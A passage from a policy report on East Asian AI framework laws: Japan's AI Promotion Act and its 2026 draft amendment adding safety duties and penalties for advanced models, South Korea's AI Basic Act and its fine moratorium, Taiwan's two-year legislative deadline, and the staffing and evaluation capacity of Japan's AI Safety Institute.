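The delays appear to have lengthened. In the seven fields where binding rules followed a framework law, all four laws from before 2000 led to binding rules within five years. Of the three later laws, only the IT Basic Act did so that quickly. The two newest laws, on space and cybersecurity, had the two longest delays, whichever date is used for cybersecurity. If the delays had fallen in random order, the chance of this would be one in 21.

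Delays are longer for recent laws even though counting only completed waits makes those laws look faster. A law passed in 2014 can't yet have a delay of more than 12 years, while one passed in 1955 could have a delay of 70.

The change may have more to do with what the laws covered than with when they were passed. HGPI reports that the scholar Yamasaki divides basic acts into four eras. Third-era acts, including those on pollution and traffic, responded to problems that rapid economic growth had already caused. The current era, which began around the 1990s, includes many laws that help the country adapt to social and technological change. A government has more reason to act quickly when smog is already making people ill than when it hopes to build a space industry that barely exists, so Japan might have regulated private rockets just as slowly in the 1960s.

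If the Diet passes the proposed penalties in 2027, binding rules for AI will have taken about two years, less time than in five of the seven completed cases.

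## Japan's AI Promotion Act: from voluntary cooperation to a draft with penalties

Japan could outline penalties for AI companies so soon after passing the AI Promotion Act partly because binding rules had been proposed before the Act. In February 2024, members of a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposed a "Basic Act on Promoting Responsible AI". Despite its title, the proposal favoured legal duties for the developers of frontier models. The Diet then passed the AI Promotion Act, which contained no penalties. The legal scholar Ikegai and the lawyers Okada and Tonomura, who had helped write the 2024 proposal, later sat on the government panel that worked out the 2026 draft.

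### How the government chose promotion

In May 2024 the government produced a paper of its own comparing binding law with guidelines. The AI Strategy Council, a group of outside experts, discussed it on 22 May. The minutes (AI戦略会議, 2024) show that the meeting lasted 40 minutes and also covered the industrial potential of generative AI. Okada was a member of the council, and Sanae Takaichi attended as minister for science and technology policy. She was prime minister when the government returned to the question in 2026.

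A study group on AI legislation first met that August. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, asked it to consider whether Japan needed a new law, as Jiji Press reported in *AI法規制で初会合* (2024). He wanted a flexible system that balanced risk against innovation and followed international guidelines. He also told the group that safety was indispensable for wider use and stronger development of AI. By that reasoning, a safety rule can be part of a promotion policy.

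The study group met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. In February 2025 it and the council published an interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), which recommended promoting AI. According to the official summary of the report, existing sector laws would deal with AI in services such as finance and energy. The government would write guidelines, and businesses would cooperate with them. The guidelines would be based on the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles for advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The government would also gather information and give companies guidance and advice.

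The reasoning in the summary partly supports the substitution view, because reassuring the public was partly a means to faster adoption. According to the summary, many Japanese people were anxious about AI and the country lagged behind others in developing and using it, so to advance AI, the government needed to ensure that it was transparent and properly used. But the experts also recommended that the government keep studying the legal system after these first measures so that it could respond to later risks. They presented promotion as a first step, as the preparation view predicts.

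The government was drafting the bill before the experts finished their report. In January 2025, Cabinet Office officials prepared *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), an article-by-article explanation for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills. The document already had what became Articles 7 and 10 in their final places. The two expert bodies held their last joint meeting on the report on 4 February, for half an hour.

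Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, who had proposed duties for frontier developers a year earlier, all attended that meeting (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025). Their attendance means that the people who knew the case for binding rules best stayed in close contact with the government throughout. It doesn't show that they had changed their minds, because an expert report of this kind is usually a compromise.

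### What the act let officials do

According to the Cabinet Office's page on the act, it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. In *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), an overview for the headquarters' expert panel, the Cabinet Office described the goal as making Japan the easiest country for developing and using AI.

Article 7, on cooperation by businesses, and Article 10, on legislation to promote AI, do little for safety. Article 16 comes closest to a supervisory power. It directs the state to collect information on AI research and use, and to analyse cases in which someone has infringed people's rights or interests by using AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way. Based on the results, the state gives businesses and others guidance, advice and information, and takes "other necessary measures".

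The act gives officials no power to fine a company or order it to do anything, even under that last phrase, which sounds broad. A company can also decline to answer an inquiry. Since 2005, ministries have been able to demand reports from companies that handle personal data and to have them punished for refusing, so in this respect the AI act was weaker than ordinary Japanese data law.

Article 16's provision on analysing cases also applies only after somebody's rights have been infringed. If officials heard that a new model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, they could collect general information about it, but without a victim they would have no case to analyse.

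The review clause in the act's supplementary provisions sets no date, unlike those in space and data law, so the government could review the act at any time or delay the review.

### The AI Basic Plan and the first inquiries

The government's first major task under the act was the AI Basic Plan, which it adopted in December 2025. By June 2026 it had drafted a revision. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in its comments on the draft (2026) that the government had allowed less than a week for responses. It asked for about a month and said it had made a similar complaint about the guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. Frequent revision keeps the plan current but gives outsiders little time to influence a document that affects the whole economy.

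In a July 2026 presentation on AI policy, the Cabinet Office gave priority to "vertical AI", meaning systems built for a particular industry, and "physical AI", which operates machines such as robots and vehicles. Its main economic argument was the labour shortage. It put the loss of working-age people outside Tokyo over 30 years at about 15 million, or a fifth. It also cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by an average of 17.2 per cent.

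Adoption remained slow in some of the fields that most need workers. The rate of generative AI use was only 8.9 per cent in health care and welfare and 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The Cabinet Office presented its picture of AI in 2030 at the same October meeting where the expert panel took up plans for amending the act. In that picture, public administration provides support to people who need it without their having to apply.

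The government also used Article 16 to investigate, and some companies did not cooperate. The working group that reviewed the act recorded this in its outline of 18 November 2026, 日本時事新聞 reports, but did not name the companies or the inquiries. Without those details, nobody outside the government can tell how often companies refused, or whether they did so to hide a danger or for another reason, such as protecting trade secrets.

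In the working group's minutes, which do not name speakers, one member said that voluntary information gathering was working in some places but not in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another asked whether the state should be able to demand a report when harm was only likely. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), the fullest account of the group's first two meetings, reports both comments.

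### One month of drafting

A new government council on AI and digital reform, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, first met on 22 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, its draft list of five issues included a review of the AI act, but the council expected to start working out stronger AI governance only in the new year. The drafting went considerably faster than the council had expected.

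The expert panel on AI strategy discussed the arrangements for a working group on 26 October. The panel exists under the AI act, as part of the machinery around the strategic headquarters, so the framework law supplied the forum in which experts discussed its own lack of enforcement powers. The working group had seven members:

- three academics: its chair Shishido, Ikegai, and the computer scientist Okazaki
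- the lawyers Okada and Tonomura
- the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA
- Naganuma, from the business federation Keidanren

Four of the group's members, Naganuma and the three people who wrote the 2024 proposal, had also attended the February 2025 meeting on the interim report. Their experience probably helped the group work quickly. The group also had a narrower membership than the earlier study group, which had included a consumer adviser and the head of AISI.

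At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office, said that a one-dimensional debate over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer adequate. Members pointed out that sector laws mostly govern the use of AI, leaving model development and testing without rules. They also discussed emergency orders and direct penalties for cases that endanger the public.

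Others urged caution. One warned against using AI law for problems that data protection and sector laws could handle. Companies might hold back if they could not tell whether a law covered them. If Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, the burden would fall mostly on Japanese companies.

On 9 November, Takaichi told an international conference on AI security hosted by the French government that Japan would go ahead with its review of the AI act and related rules. Two days later, the secretariat gave the working group a first draft that included a safety duty, reports to the state, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. Kyodo News, as relayed by the Chinese site IT之家, reported that the aim was to let the government act against malicious companies that refused to talk to it. An overall plan for the reform was due by the end of the year.

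The group held its third session on 18 November by circulating papers. The resulting outline split the reporting duty into incident reports and answers to official demands, and gave AISI a larger role. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* describes a duty, apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, for providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Kyodo's 29 November report, also relayed by IT之家, lists loss of control, in which AI departs from what its makers intended, as another threat the bill should address.

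As of 6 December 2026, Japan's government had an outline of the bill but had not yet submitted the bill to the Diet. The government said it aimed to finalise the text early and then submit it, but the working group's outline gave no date.

### What the draft would require

The working group began by saying that regulating AI development and use as such would not be appropriate, and that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting both. Guidelines and existing laws would still deal with most risks. New duties would apply only where those laws could not handle unknown risks or harm on an unprecedented scale.

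The secretariat had shown the group a grid that divided AI systems by capability and risks by type. It proposed new legal rules for only one of the four boxes, which covered certain risks from AI above a set level of capability. These risks are misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, and unexpected behaviour by the AI that seriously disrupts society. The capability test covers AI that could play a central part in causing such harm. A specialised system with little potential to cause it would probably be exempt.

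日本時事新聞 lists five matters that the outline would put into law:

- **Safety duty.** Providers must take measures to keep people safe from the risks of their AI.
- **Reports.** They must report serious harm, and answer when the state demands information.
- **Recommendations and orders.** The state can recommend safety measures and order a provider to take them.
- **Penalties.** These apply to breaches of the reporting duty or of an order.
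- **AISI.** The institute, which already evaluates the safety of AI models, gets a larger role.

The penalties would be indirect, as they have mostly been in Japanese data law. This approach suits the problem the government had under Article 16, where companies did not respond, though it is less suited to a company that always responds promptly but takes poor precautions.

It is unclear whether companies could be penalized for ignoring a recommendation. In explaining indirect penalties, the working group referred to companies that ignored a demand for a report or a recommendation, but its list of legal provisions attaches penalties to reports and orders. Jiji Press's account of the November bill mentions only orders. If ignoring a recommendation were punishable, officials could act one step sooner in an emergency. Otherwise, they would first have to issue an order, as in data law.

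The duties would fall on companies that provide information services using AI. A company that builds another firm's model into its own product could usually leave safety to the original provider, which is sensible for a small business with a customer service chatbot. The working group was wary of imposing the same duties on both companies. But a definition based on services may miss a developer that uses a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory, even though members had noted the lack of rules for development and testing. Anyone can also run a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and members pointed out that the state may not know who made such a model.

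The outline gives neither a numerical threshold nor a maximum penalty, so nobody can yet judge how strict the law would be. The government gave the working group figures for the European and American laws, which use the number of calculations needed to train a model as a rough measure of its capability:

| | Models covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose models presumed to pose "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ calculations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million |
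| California and similar US state laws | Foundation models from 10²⁶ calculations | Civil penalty of $1 million |
| Japan's outline | Models with the capability to play a central part in serious harm; no figure yet | No figure yet |

The American threshold is ten times as high as the European one. At the first meeting, a member argued that Japan should also test what models can do, because the computation needed for a given capability will keep falling. Capability tests would track the danger more closely, but a company may not be able to predict their results, whereas it can calculate in advance how much computation it will use. The working group wanted both a measure of capability and criteria clear enough for companies to know whether the law applies to them, and it will be difficult to fully achieve both.

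The outline would cover foreign providers as a matter of course if people in Japan used their services "to a certain extent". This is understandable, because a law confined to Japanese companies would miss most of the leading models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have operations in Japan that officials can contact, but a provider with no staff or assets there could ignore an order with few consequences. Japan's product safety laws partly address this problem by requiring foreign sellers to appoint a representative in the country, and legislators could copy that requirement.

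### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from abroad, and NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers from OpenAI and Sakana AI, which makes it harder to tell how much the industry shaped the outline.

Anthropic went furthest in support of regulation. Its Japanese branch called voluntary efforts "insufficient" and backed clear rules and government oversight, limited to the developers of the most advanced models. It said suitable legal duties would include reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. It also asked that several countries accept the same model evaluation and the same report, and that its reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards any legal duty in Japan. Anthropic would thus accept obligations that also bound its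 main rivals, while limiting the cost of complying in many countries.

Google was warier, advising against a rigid approach to frontier AI and asking the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted any reporting duty to match the existing one for cyber incidents and to cover only events that had caused serious damage in Japan. But it also asked for safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its home country or whether it published its model's weights.

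SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was concerned about trade secrets and competition, and asked the state to demand only necessary information. It also argued that rules that did not cover services run from abroad would put Japanese companies that took precautions at a disadvantage.

The outline met many of these requests. The working group promised to align the rules with foreign law, avoid duplicate paperwork, take account of trade secrets and cover foreign services. The five listed provisions do not include approval before release, an omission Google would welcome, or the risk report every six months that Anthropic had suggested. The group went beyond Google's position in one important respect. It wanted the government to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm was likely, and not only after it had happened, which would be too late for the most dangerous uses of AI.

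The outline resembles the companies' requests, but this does not prove that the companies wrote it. The secretariat had already written its four main provisions before the hearing, and some of the requests, such as equal treatment for foreign companies, repeat what members had said two weeks earlier. The companies may have had more influence over the safeguards for business that appeared in the next version.

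### Easier rules for using AI

The government was also considering deregulation while the working group drafted new duties. On 27 November, the day the bill's outline appeared, the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council set up five working groups. Their subjects include self-driving taxis and the use of AI in work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, according to 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026). The council plans to report around May 2027. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* describes the purpose as easing regulations that hinder the spread of AI and self-driving vehicles.

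Another panel began work at the Digital Agency on 24 November. It is considering how much of a licensed professional's work an AI system may do, and who is responsible for contracts made by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf), such as an order that exceeds the owner's budget. The panel was due to meet again on 3 December and settle its basic approach by the end of the year, according to 日本時事新聞. The council on digital reform had also invited companies to name the rules that hindered them.

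A government can reasonably pursue both these reforms and the draft amendment. A rule that only a qualified person may prepare a legal document protects clients from bad advice, while the amendment is aimed at attacks and accidents that could harm large numbers of people. But some existing rules on professional work and driving also protect people from physical or financial harm, and the working group is relying on sector laws to deal with most AI risks. If the reforms loosen those laws too far, the amendment's narrow scope will be harder to justify.

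Some of the reformers want stronger rules in places. In a June 2026 opinion, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council called for the "modernisation" of regulation, by which they meant that the state should set rules according to risk, which could include adding new rules or tightening old ones, and improve enforcement. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published a month earlier, has a section on moving from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". Shiozaki's remark about a flat debate in October fits this thinking.

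### Why the government changed course

The review clause gave the government a convenient legal basis for the change, but it sets no deadline, so it can't explain the timing. Officials could also have proposed an amendment without it. The institutions the act created probably mattered more. An expert panel and a Cabinet Office secretariat were already in place, and a working group could start two days after the panel discussed it. Assembling the same people from nothing might have taken months, although Japanese governments have created such bodies by cabinet decision before.

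The failure of some Article 16 inquiries better explains what is in the draft. A government whose questions had gone unanswered would want a power to demand reports, and the outline centres on that power. The evidence for the failure comes from a body that was arguing for stronger powers, so it warrants some caution. But members wary of overregulation also doubted that voluntary inquiry was enough, and Anthropic said much the same about companies' voluntary efforts.

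AI-assisted attacks best explain the speed of the review. The expert panel discussed the working group on 26 October, the day Takaichi told ministers to collect information from the victims of that autumn's cyberattacks. The group finished its outline within a month, before the date by which the council on digital reform had expected detailed work on governance to begin. The review had other causes too. Part of the ruling party had wanted legal rules for frontier models since 2024, and the working group was also concerned about biological and nuclear terrorism and about AI that behaves unexpectedly, which computer break-ins alone would not explain.

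Foreign law influenced the design of Japan's draft more than the decision to propose binding rules. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, yet Japan still chose a law without penalties the following year. California's law on frontier models came in September 2025, after Japan's act, and made it harder to argue that binding rules were peculiar to Europe. By 2026 the largest developers had to comply with such rules elsewhere, so similar duties in Japan would add less to their burden. The working group cited both laws as part of its case for acting, and it wanted to stay in line with them, which helps explain why it limited the duties to the most capable models.

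The 2025 act may have both prepared for binding rules and delayed them. If the government had adopted the LDP members' proposal of February 2024, it could have had enforceable duties by 2025. Instead, companies spent at least 18 months under an inquiry system that some of them felt free to ignore. But there was little political demand for strict rules in early 2025, when ministers were more worried that Japan was falling behind. The realistic alternative to the promotion act may have been no AI law at all. In that case, the delay did less harm than it seems, and the government gained a record of refusals that it could use to argue for penalties.

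## South Korea and Taiwan: AI framework laws with duties built in or ordered

Japan's government began with an AI law that placed no binding duties on companies and turned to penalties after some companies ignored its questions. South Korea wrote duties and fines into its framework law from the start. Taiwan passed a law that sets out principles, but gave its ministries two years to bring other laws into line with it.

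### Promotion and regulation in one Korean statute

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions. It took effect on 22 January 2026. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report from an American technology policy think tank, calls South Korea the first country to combine an AI strategy, an industrial policy and regulation in a single statute.

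The combination is also unusual for a Korean basic act, since such acts, as Park found, generally leave rights and duties to other laws. The AI act does include the usual parts, among them a master plan, a strategy committee chaired by the president and a long chapter on supporting the industry. But the chapter after that imposes duties on companies. The news agency Newsis and CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation, give the main categories:

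| Type of AI | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images and other content | Tell users that AI made the content, for example with a watermark |
| High-impact AI | Systems used in listed fields such as medicine, energy, transport and student assessment; the government can add fields by decree | Tell users in advance, plan how to manage risks, and keep humans in oversight |
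| Very large models | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations that also meet two other conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and monitor the system continuously |

The computing threshold is the same as California's and ten times the European one. But the duty applies only if a model above the threshold also uses the most advanced technology and threatens people's basic rights broadly and seriously. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* describes the government's aim as minimal regulation, and requiring all three conditions fits that aim. A developer can dispute the third condition even if its model is far above the threshold, and the duty doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less computation.

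Some Korean legislators see this gap. In August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The bill would bring the Korean law closer to Japan's draft, which would define the models it covers by their capabilities.

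### A maximum fine of about $20,000

The highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. It applies to companies that fail to give users the required notice. According to the law firm Cooley's overview, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), it also applies to foreign companies that fail to appoint a required representative in South Korea, and to companies that disobey a corrective order or refuse an inspection.

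The act therefore punishes a missing notice directly, but a developer that never assessed the risks of a very large model would be fined only if it then defied the authorities. This still puts the act at level 3 on the scale, because the state can order a company to take safety measures and fine it for refusing. The fine is tiny for a frontier developer, whereas California's law allows a penalty of $1 million. Obeying an order to suspend a service could cost a company much more than the fine for ignoring it.

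The representative may prove more useful than the fine. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, explains that a foreign AI company may need one if it meets any of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

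Japan's product safety laws use a similar device for foreign sellers.

### In force, but without fines

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act and wrote the decree that fills in its details. It promised a draft by the end of June 2025 but did not publish one until 8 September, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. In late December, a month before the act took effect, the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

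This grace period lasts at least a year. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that it also covers investigations and corrective orders, so the ministry has suspended almost all its powers. The only exceptions are cases such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. Meanwhile, a help desk advises companies. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

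Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reports that civil society groups responded to the decree by calling the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would make Korean AI less competitive. Both complaints can be right, because companies must spend money preparing for the rules even while nobody enforces them.

Many companies were unsure what to prepare for. By September 2026 the help desk had received 461 online inquiries, almost half of them about the duty to inform users, the newspaper Electronic Times reported. Companies also struggled with the boundaries of high-impact AI. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a large business group, proposed 19 changes to the act and objected that AI for a company's own staff faces the same rules as AI for customers, according to the newspaper Busan Ilbo. A lawyer quoted by ZDNet Korea in November said the law also leaves gaps in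 protection because it has no adequate procedure for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027, when the grace period could end, but may take until the middle of the year, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reports. Officials could therefore start fining companies before they settle the criteria. The Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, made this argument on 8 December 2026 when it asked for a longer grace period, according to the Electronic Times. The argument is reasonable for high-impact AI, but weaker for a simple duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Few small companies seem to have prepared before the act took effect. In a survey presented in January 2026, only 2 per cent of 101 start-ups had a plan for complying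 and were working on it.

A year without fines is less unusual than the critics suggest. Japanese companies had almost two years between the passage of the 2003 data law and its first duties for business, and two years for the Space Activities Act. If the Korean ministry starts to enforce the act in January 2027, about 25 months will have passed since the vote. But Japan delayed the duties themselves, whereas South Korea has let companies get used to breaking a law that is already in force, a problem that an extension would make worse.

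A more lasting weakness is that the science ministry, which enforces the law, also promotes the AI industry, as METI promoted nuclear power while its agency inspected reactors. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September 2026 that a country trying to catch up should not slow itself down, though it needs brakes that work (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*). South Korea has an independent data protection authority but no dedicated AI regulator.

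### Amendments that have mostly favoured promotion

The Assembly first amended the act on 31 December 2025, before it took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The amendment defined training data, gave AI research institutes a legal basis and renamed the "National AI Committee" the "National AI Strategy Committee". IAPP sees the new name as a move from oversight to economic growth, although a name is weak evidence of how a committee will behave. The newspaper Edaily reports that, since 21 July 2026, further provisions have required public bodies to consider AI products first when making purchases and have supported people who have difficulty using AI. None of these changes strengthened the safety duties.

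A broader revision is under way. In March 2026 the science ministry set up a group of about 50 academics, industry representatives and civil society members, and a smaller team began to draft clauses in September. ZDNet Korea reports that the ministry planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter, and that the drafters might offer alternative versions of the most disputed clauses. Legislators have proposed both adding and removing duties. One bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and another would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction.

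Members of the Assembly introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. On 6 November the strategy committee adopted principles for this legislation. According to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026), the committee wants ministries to amend the AI act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties rather than add to them. It makes an exception when misuse of AI has become a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing laws can't handle it, in which case it wants the government to legislate quickly. South Korea's policy is therefore to act as the shock view predicts governments will.

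### Taiwan's two-year deadline

Taiwan's legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. The act sets out seven principles: sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy, is the central authority for the act. The premier leads a strategy committee, much as Japan's prime minister leads the AI headquarters.

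Taiwan's act divides the work of regulation between ministries. The Ministry of Digital Affairs develops a framework for classifying AI risks, in line with international standards. The ministry in charge of each sector then uses it to write that sector's rules, so health officials would cover diagnostic software and financial regulators would cover credit scoring. The government has until January 2028, two years after the act took effect, to fill gaps in the law and revise laws that conflict with the act.

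Taiwan's act has no penalties, so it can't rank above level 1 on the scale, and most of its clauses are level 0 because they address only the government. But its instruction to legislate is stronger than the one in Japan's AI law, which concerns promotion and has no date. The closest Japanese parallel is the Basic Space Act, but Japan missed the two-year target that a Diet resolution set for a licensing law by six years. Taiwan's deadline should be harder to ignore because it is in the statute, but Japan also missed a deadline in the Basic Space Act's supplementary provisions. A ministry could also meet Taiwan's deadline by concluding that its existing laws are good enough.

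Rules written by sector should suit the sectors they cover, because each ministry knows the companies and the likely accidents, but they fit frontier models badly. A general model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen belongs to no single sector, and each ministry may expect another to deal with it. Japan's working group found the same gap in the country's sector laws.

### An earlier Korean test: personal data

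South Korea began with narrow duties and later passed a general law on personal data. In 1995 the Assembly passed the Framework Act on Informatisation Promotion, which resembled Japan's later IT Basic Act. The Korean act provided for a national plan, a committee under the prime minister and a fund to spread the use of information technology.

Legislators created the first new duties for private companies in 1999, about three and a half years later, by adding data protection rules to a law on communications networks. Those rules mainly covered online services. Many other businesses, including most shops and associations, had no general duty to protect personal data until the Personal Information Protection Act of March 2011, more than 15 years after the framework act. Legislators had been introducing bills for such a law since 2004, and in 2008 a leak at the online marketplace Auction exposed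 the data of more than ten million people.

The 2011 act created a Personal Information Protection Commission, but a ministry kept most of the enforcement powers. The Assembly voted to make the commission a full regulator only in January 2020, over 24 years after the framework act. South Korea, like Japan, had a long gap between its first data duties and a regulator.

This sequence is mixed evidence for a trade-off between early and late duties. The later general law was better designed, since it covered businesses that the 1999 rules had missed. But many people went without protection during the 12 years between them, and the early rules may have made the general law seem less urgent. Waiting also didn't solve the problem of enforcement. Fifteen years after the general law, The Korea Herald's *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (October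 2026) described a bill to punish companies that obstruct investigations of data leaks.

For AI, the main argument for waiting is that Japan's draft is well targeted. It concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, while much of the early work under the Korean act has concerned labels. But Korean officials have already learned from the act's duties where the definitions fail, and the ministry could use those lessons to improve them. Japan's draft has not yet been tested in this way. A country can also combine the approaches by starting with a few clear duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and adding others as it learns more.

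### When the evidence will arrive

South Korea's AI framework law contained duties from the start, as Japan's 1961 disaster act did, so it can't show how long binding rules take to follow a framework law. It does show that legislators can include such duties in an AI framework law and still win nearly unanimous support. Taiwan adds a new case of waiting for binding rules, and that wait has lasted less than a year. In both cases, people can still record their predictions before the result is known, which is no longer possible for the famous Japanese examples.

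| Date | Event | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Korean grace period reaches its minimum length | Investigations and orders would show that early duties can become real; repeated extensions would support the substitution view |
| First half of 2027 | The Korean ministry's latest target for new high-impact guidelines | Clear criteria would remove the main argument for delaying fines |
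| January 2028 | Taiwan's deadline for revising its laws | New enforceable duties would support the preparation view; revised guidelines alone would not |

If South Korea's ministry ordered a large developer to correct a poor risk assessment and the developer complied, that would be much stronger evidence of working regulation than the first fines. The ministry could fine several small companies for missing labels without ever examining a frontier model. In Taiwan, a single binding law by January 2028 would be quick by Japanese standards, but it would have to cover general-purpose models to be useful evidence about frontier AI.

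## Whether promotion builds the capacity to oversee frontier AI

Under Japan's draft amendment, officials would have to decide which AI models are dangerous enough to regulate, whether a company's precautions are adequate, and when to order changes. They can't do this well without people who understand the models. On the preparation view, a promotion law should help because the state can hire experts and get to know the companies before it has to regulate them. Japan has had an AI safety institute since 2024, which provides some evidence on whether this works.

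### Five parts of state capacity

A government needs five things to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models:

- Technical staff who can build and attack AI systems themselves. Officials who can only read companies' reports may not notice what the companies left out.
- The ability to evaluate models. This takes computing power, a secure place to run tests, and good tests for abilities such as finding software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators also need to see a model before its release, while the company can still change it.
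- The power to obtain information. Often only the developer knows how its safeguards have failed or whether someone has stolen a model, and it may prefer not to say.
- Authority over foreign firms, which make most of the leading models.
- Independence from the body that promotes AI. An evaluator must be able to publish a bad result even if it embarrasses ministers who want people to use more AI.

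A budget can pay for staff and tests, but information powers, authority abroad and independence depend mostly on statutes.

### What AISI can do

Prime Minister Kishida called for a Japanese AI safety institute (AISI) in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024, three months after its British counterpart. AISI is an office inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which METI and the Digital Agency supervise, and it has no founding statute. The government set it up 15 months before the Diet passed the AI law, so Japan did not need a framework law to create it.

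Twelve ministries and agencies take part in AISI Japan's work, along with five research bodies, according to its *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. Most of the institute's publications are guides on subjects such as data quality, incident response and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

In April 2026, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) that AISI, unlike its foreign counterparts, did not have the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. AISI had published a dataset that another institute created and a testing tool that it had paid NEC and others to develop. It had not checked models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that AISI had ended up producing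 only guides for companies. This conclusion may be slightly too harsh, since the same paper credits AISI with leading joint testing in an international network of similar institutes.

AISI had 31 staff at the time, some of whom also held posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. It had received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The British institute had more than 200 staff, about 90 of them technical experts, and had started with £100 million. But the American centre had only about 30 people in 2024 and still had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, so a small staff doesn't fully explain why AISI lacked similar access.

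AISI's main link to a frontier developer is a memorandum it signed with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The two agreed to share information on evaluation, develop tests together and exchange views on where AI is heading. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to unreleased models, although the government hopes to evaluate new products from companies that sign such agreements.

### The planned expansion

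In the first AI Basic Plan, adopted in December 2025, the government promised to double AISI's staff immediately, with Britain as the benchmark. Prime Minister Takaichi went further that month and told ministers to aim for 200 people. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen AISI, 23 times the amount a year earlier.

The April roadmap was less ambitious, with targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, and no date for reaching 200. The government also asked ministries to lend AISI 13 officials for one or two years. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as health care and robotics, three would help run the institute, and only three would work on AI security and national defence. In July, the Cabinet Office still described the doubling as planned. It is unclear whether AISI had reached 60 people by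 December 2026.

The targets for the new money are also modest. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for one programme under the supplementary budget, sets targets of one guide, one risk-assessment tool, three datasets, one evaluation program and a certification scheme. AISI could meet these targets without testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The April roadmap includes such tests, for instance on chemical and biological weapons, but only after AISI has built the facilities.

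### The headquarters and its secretariat

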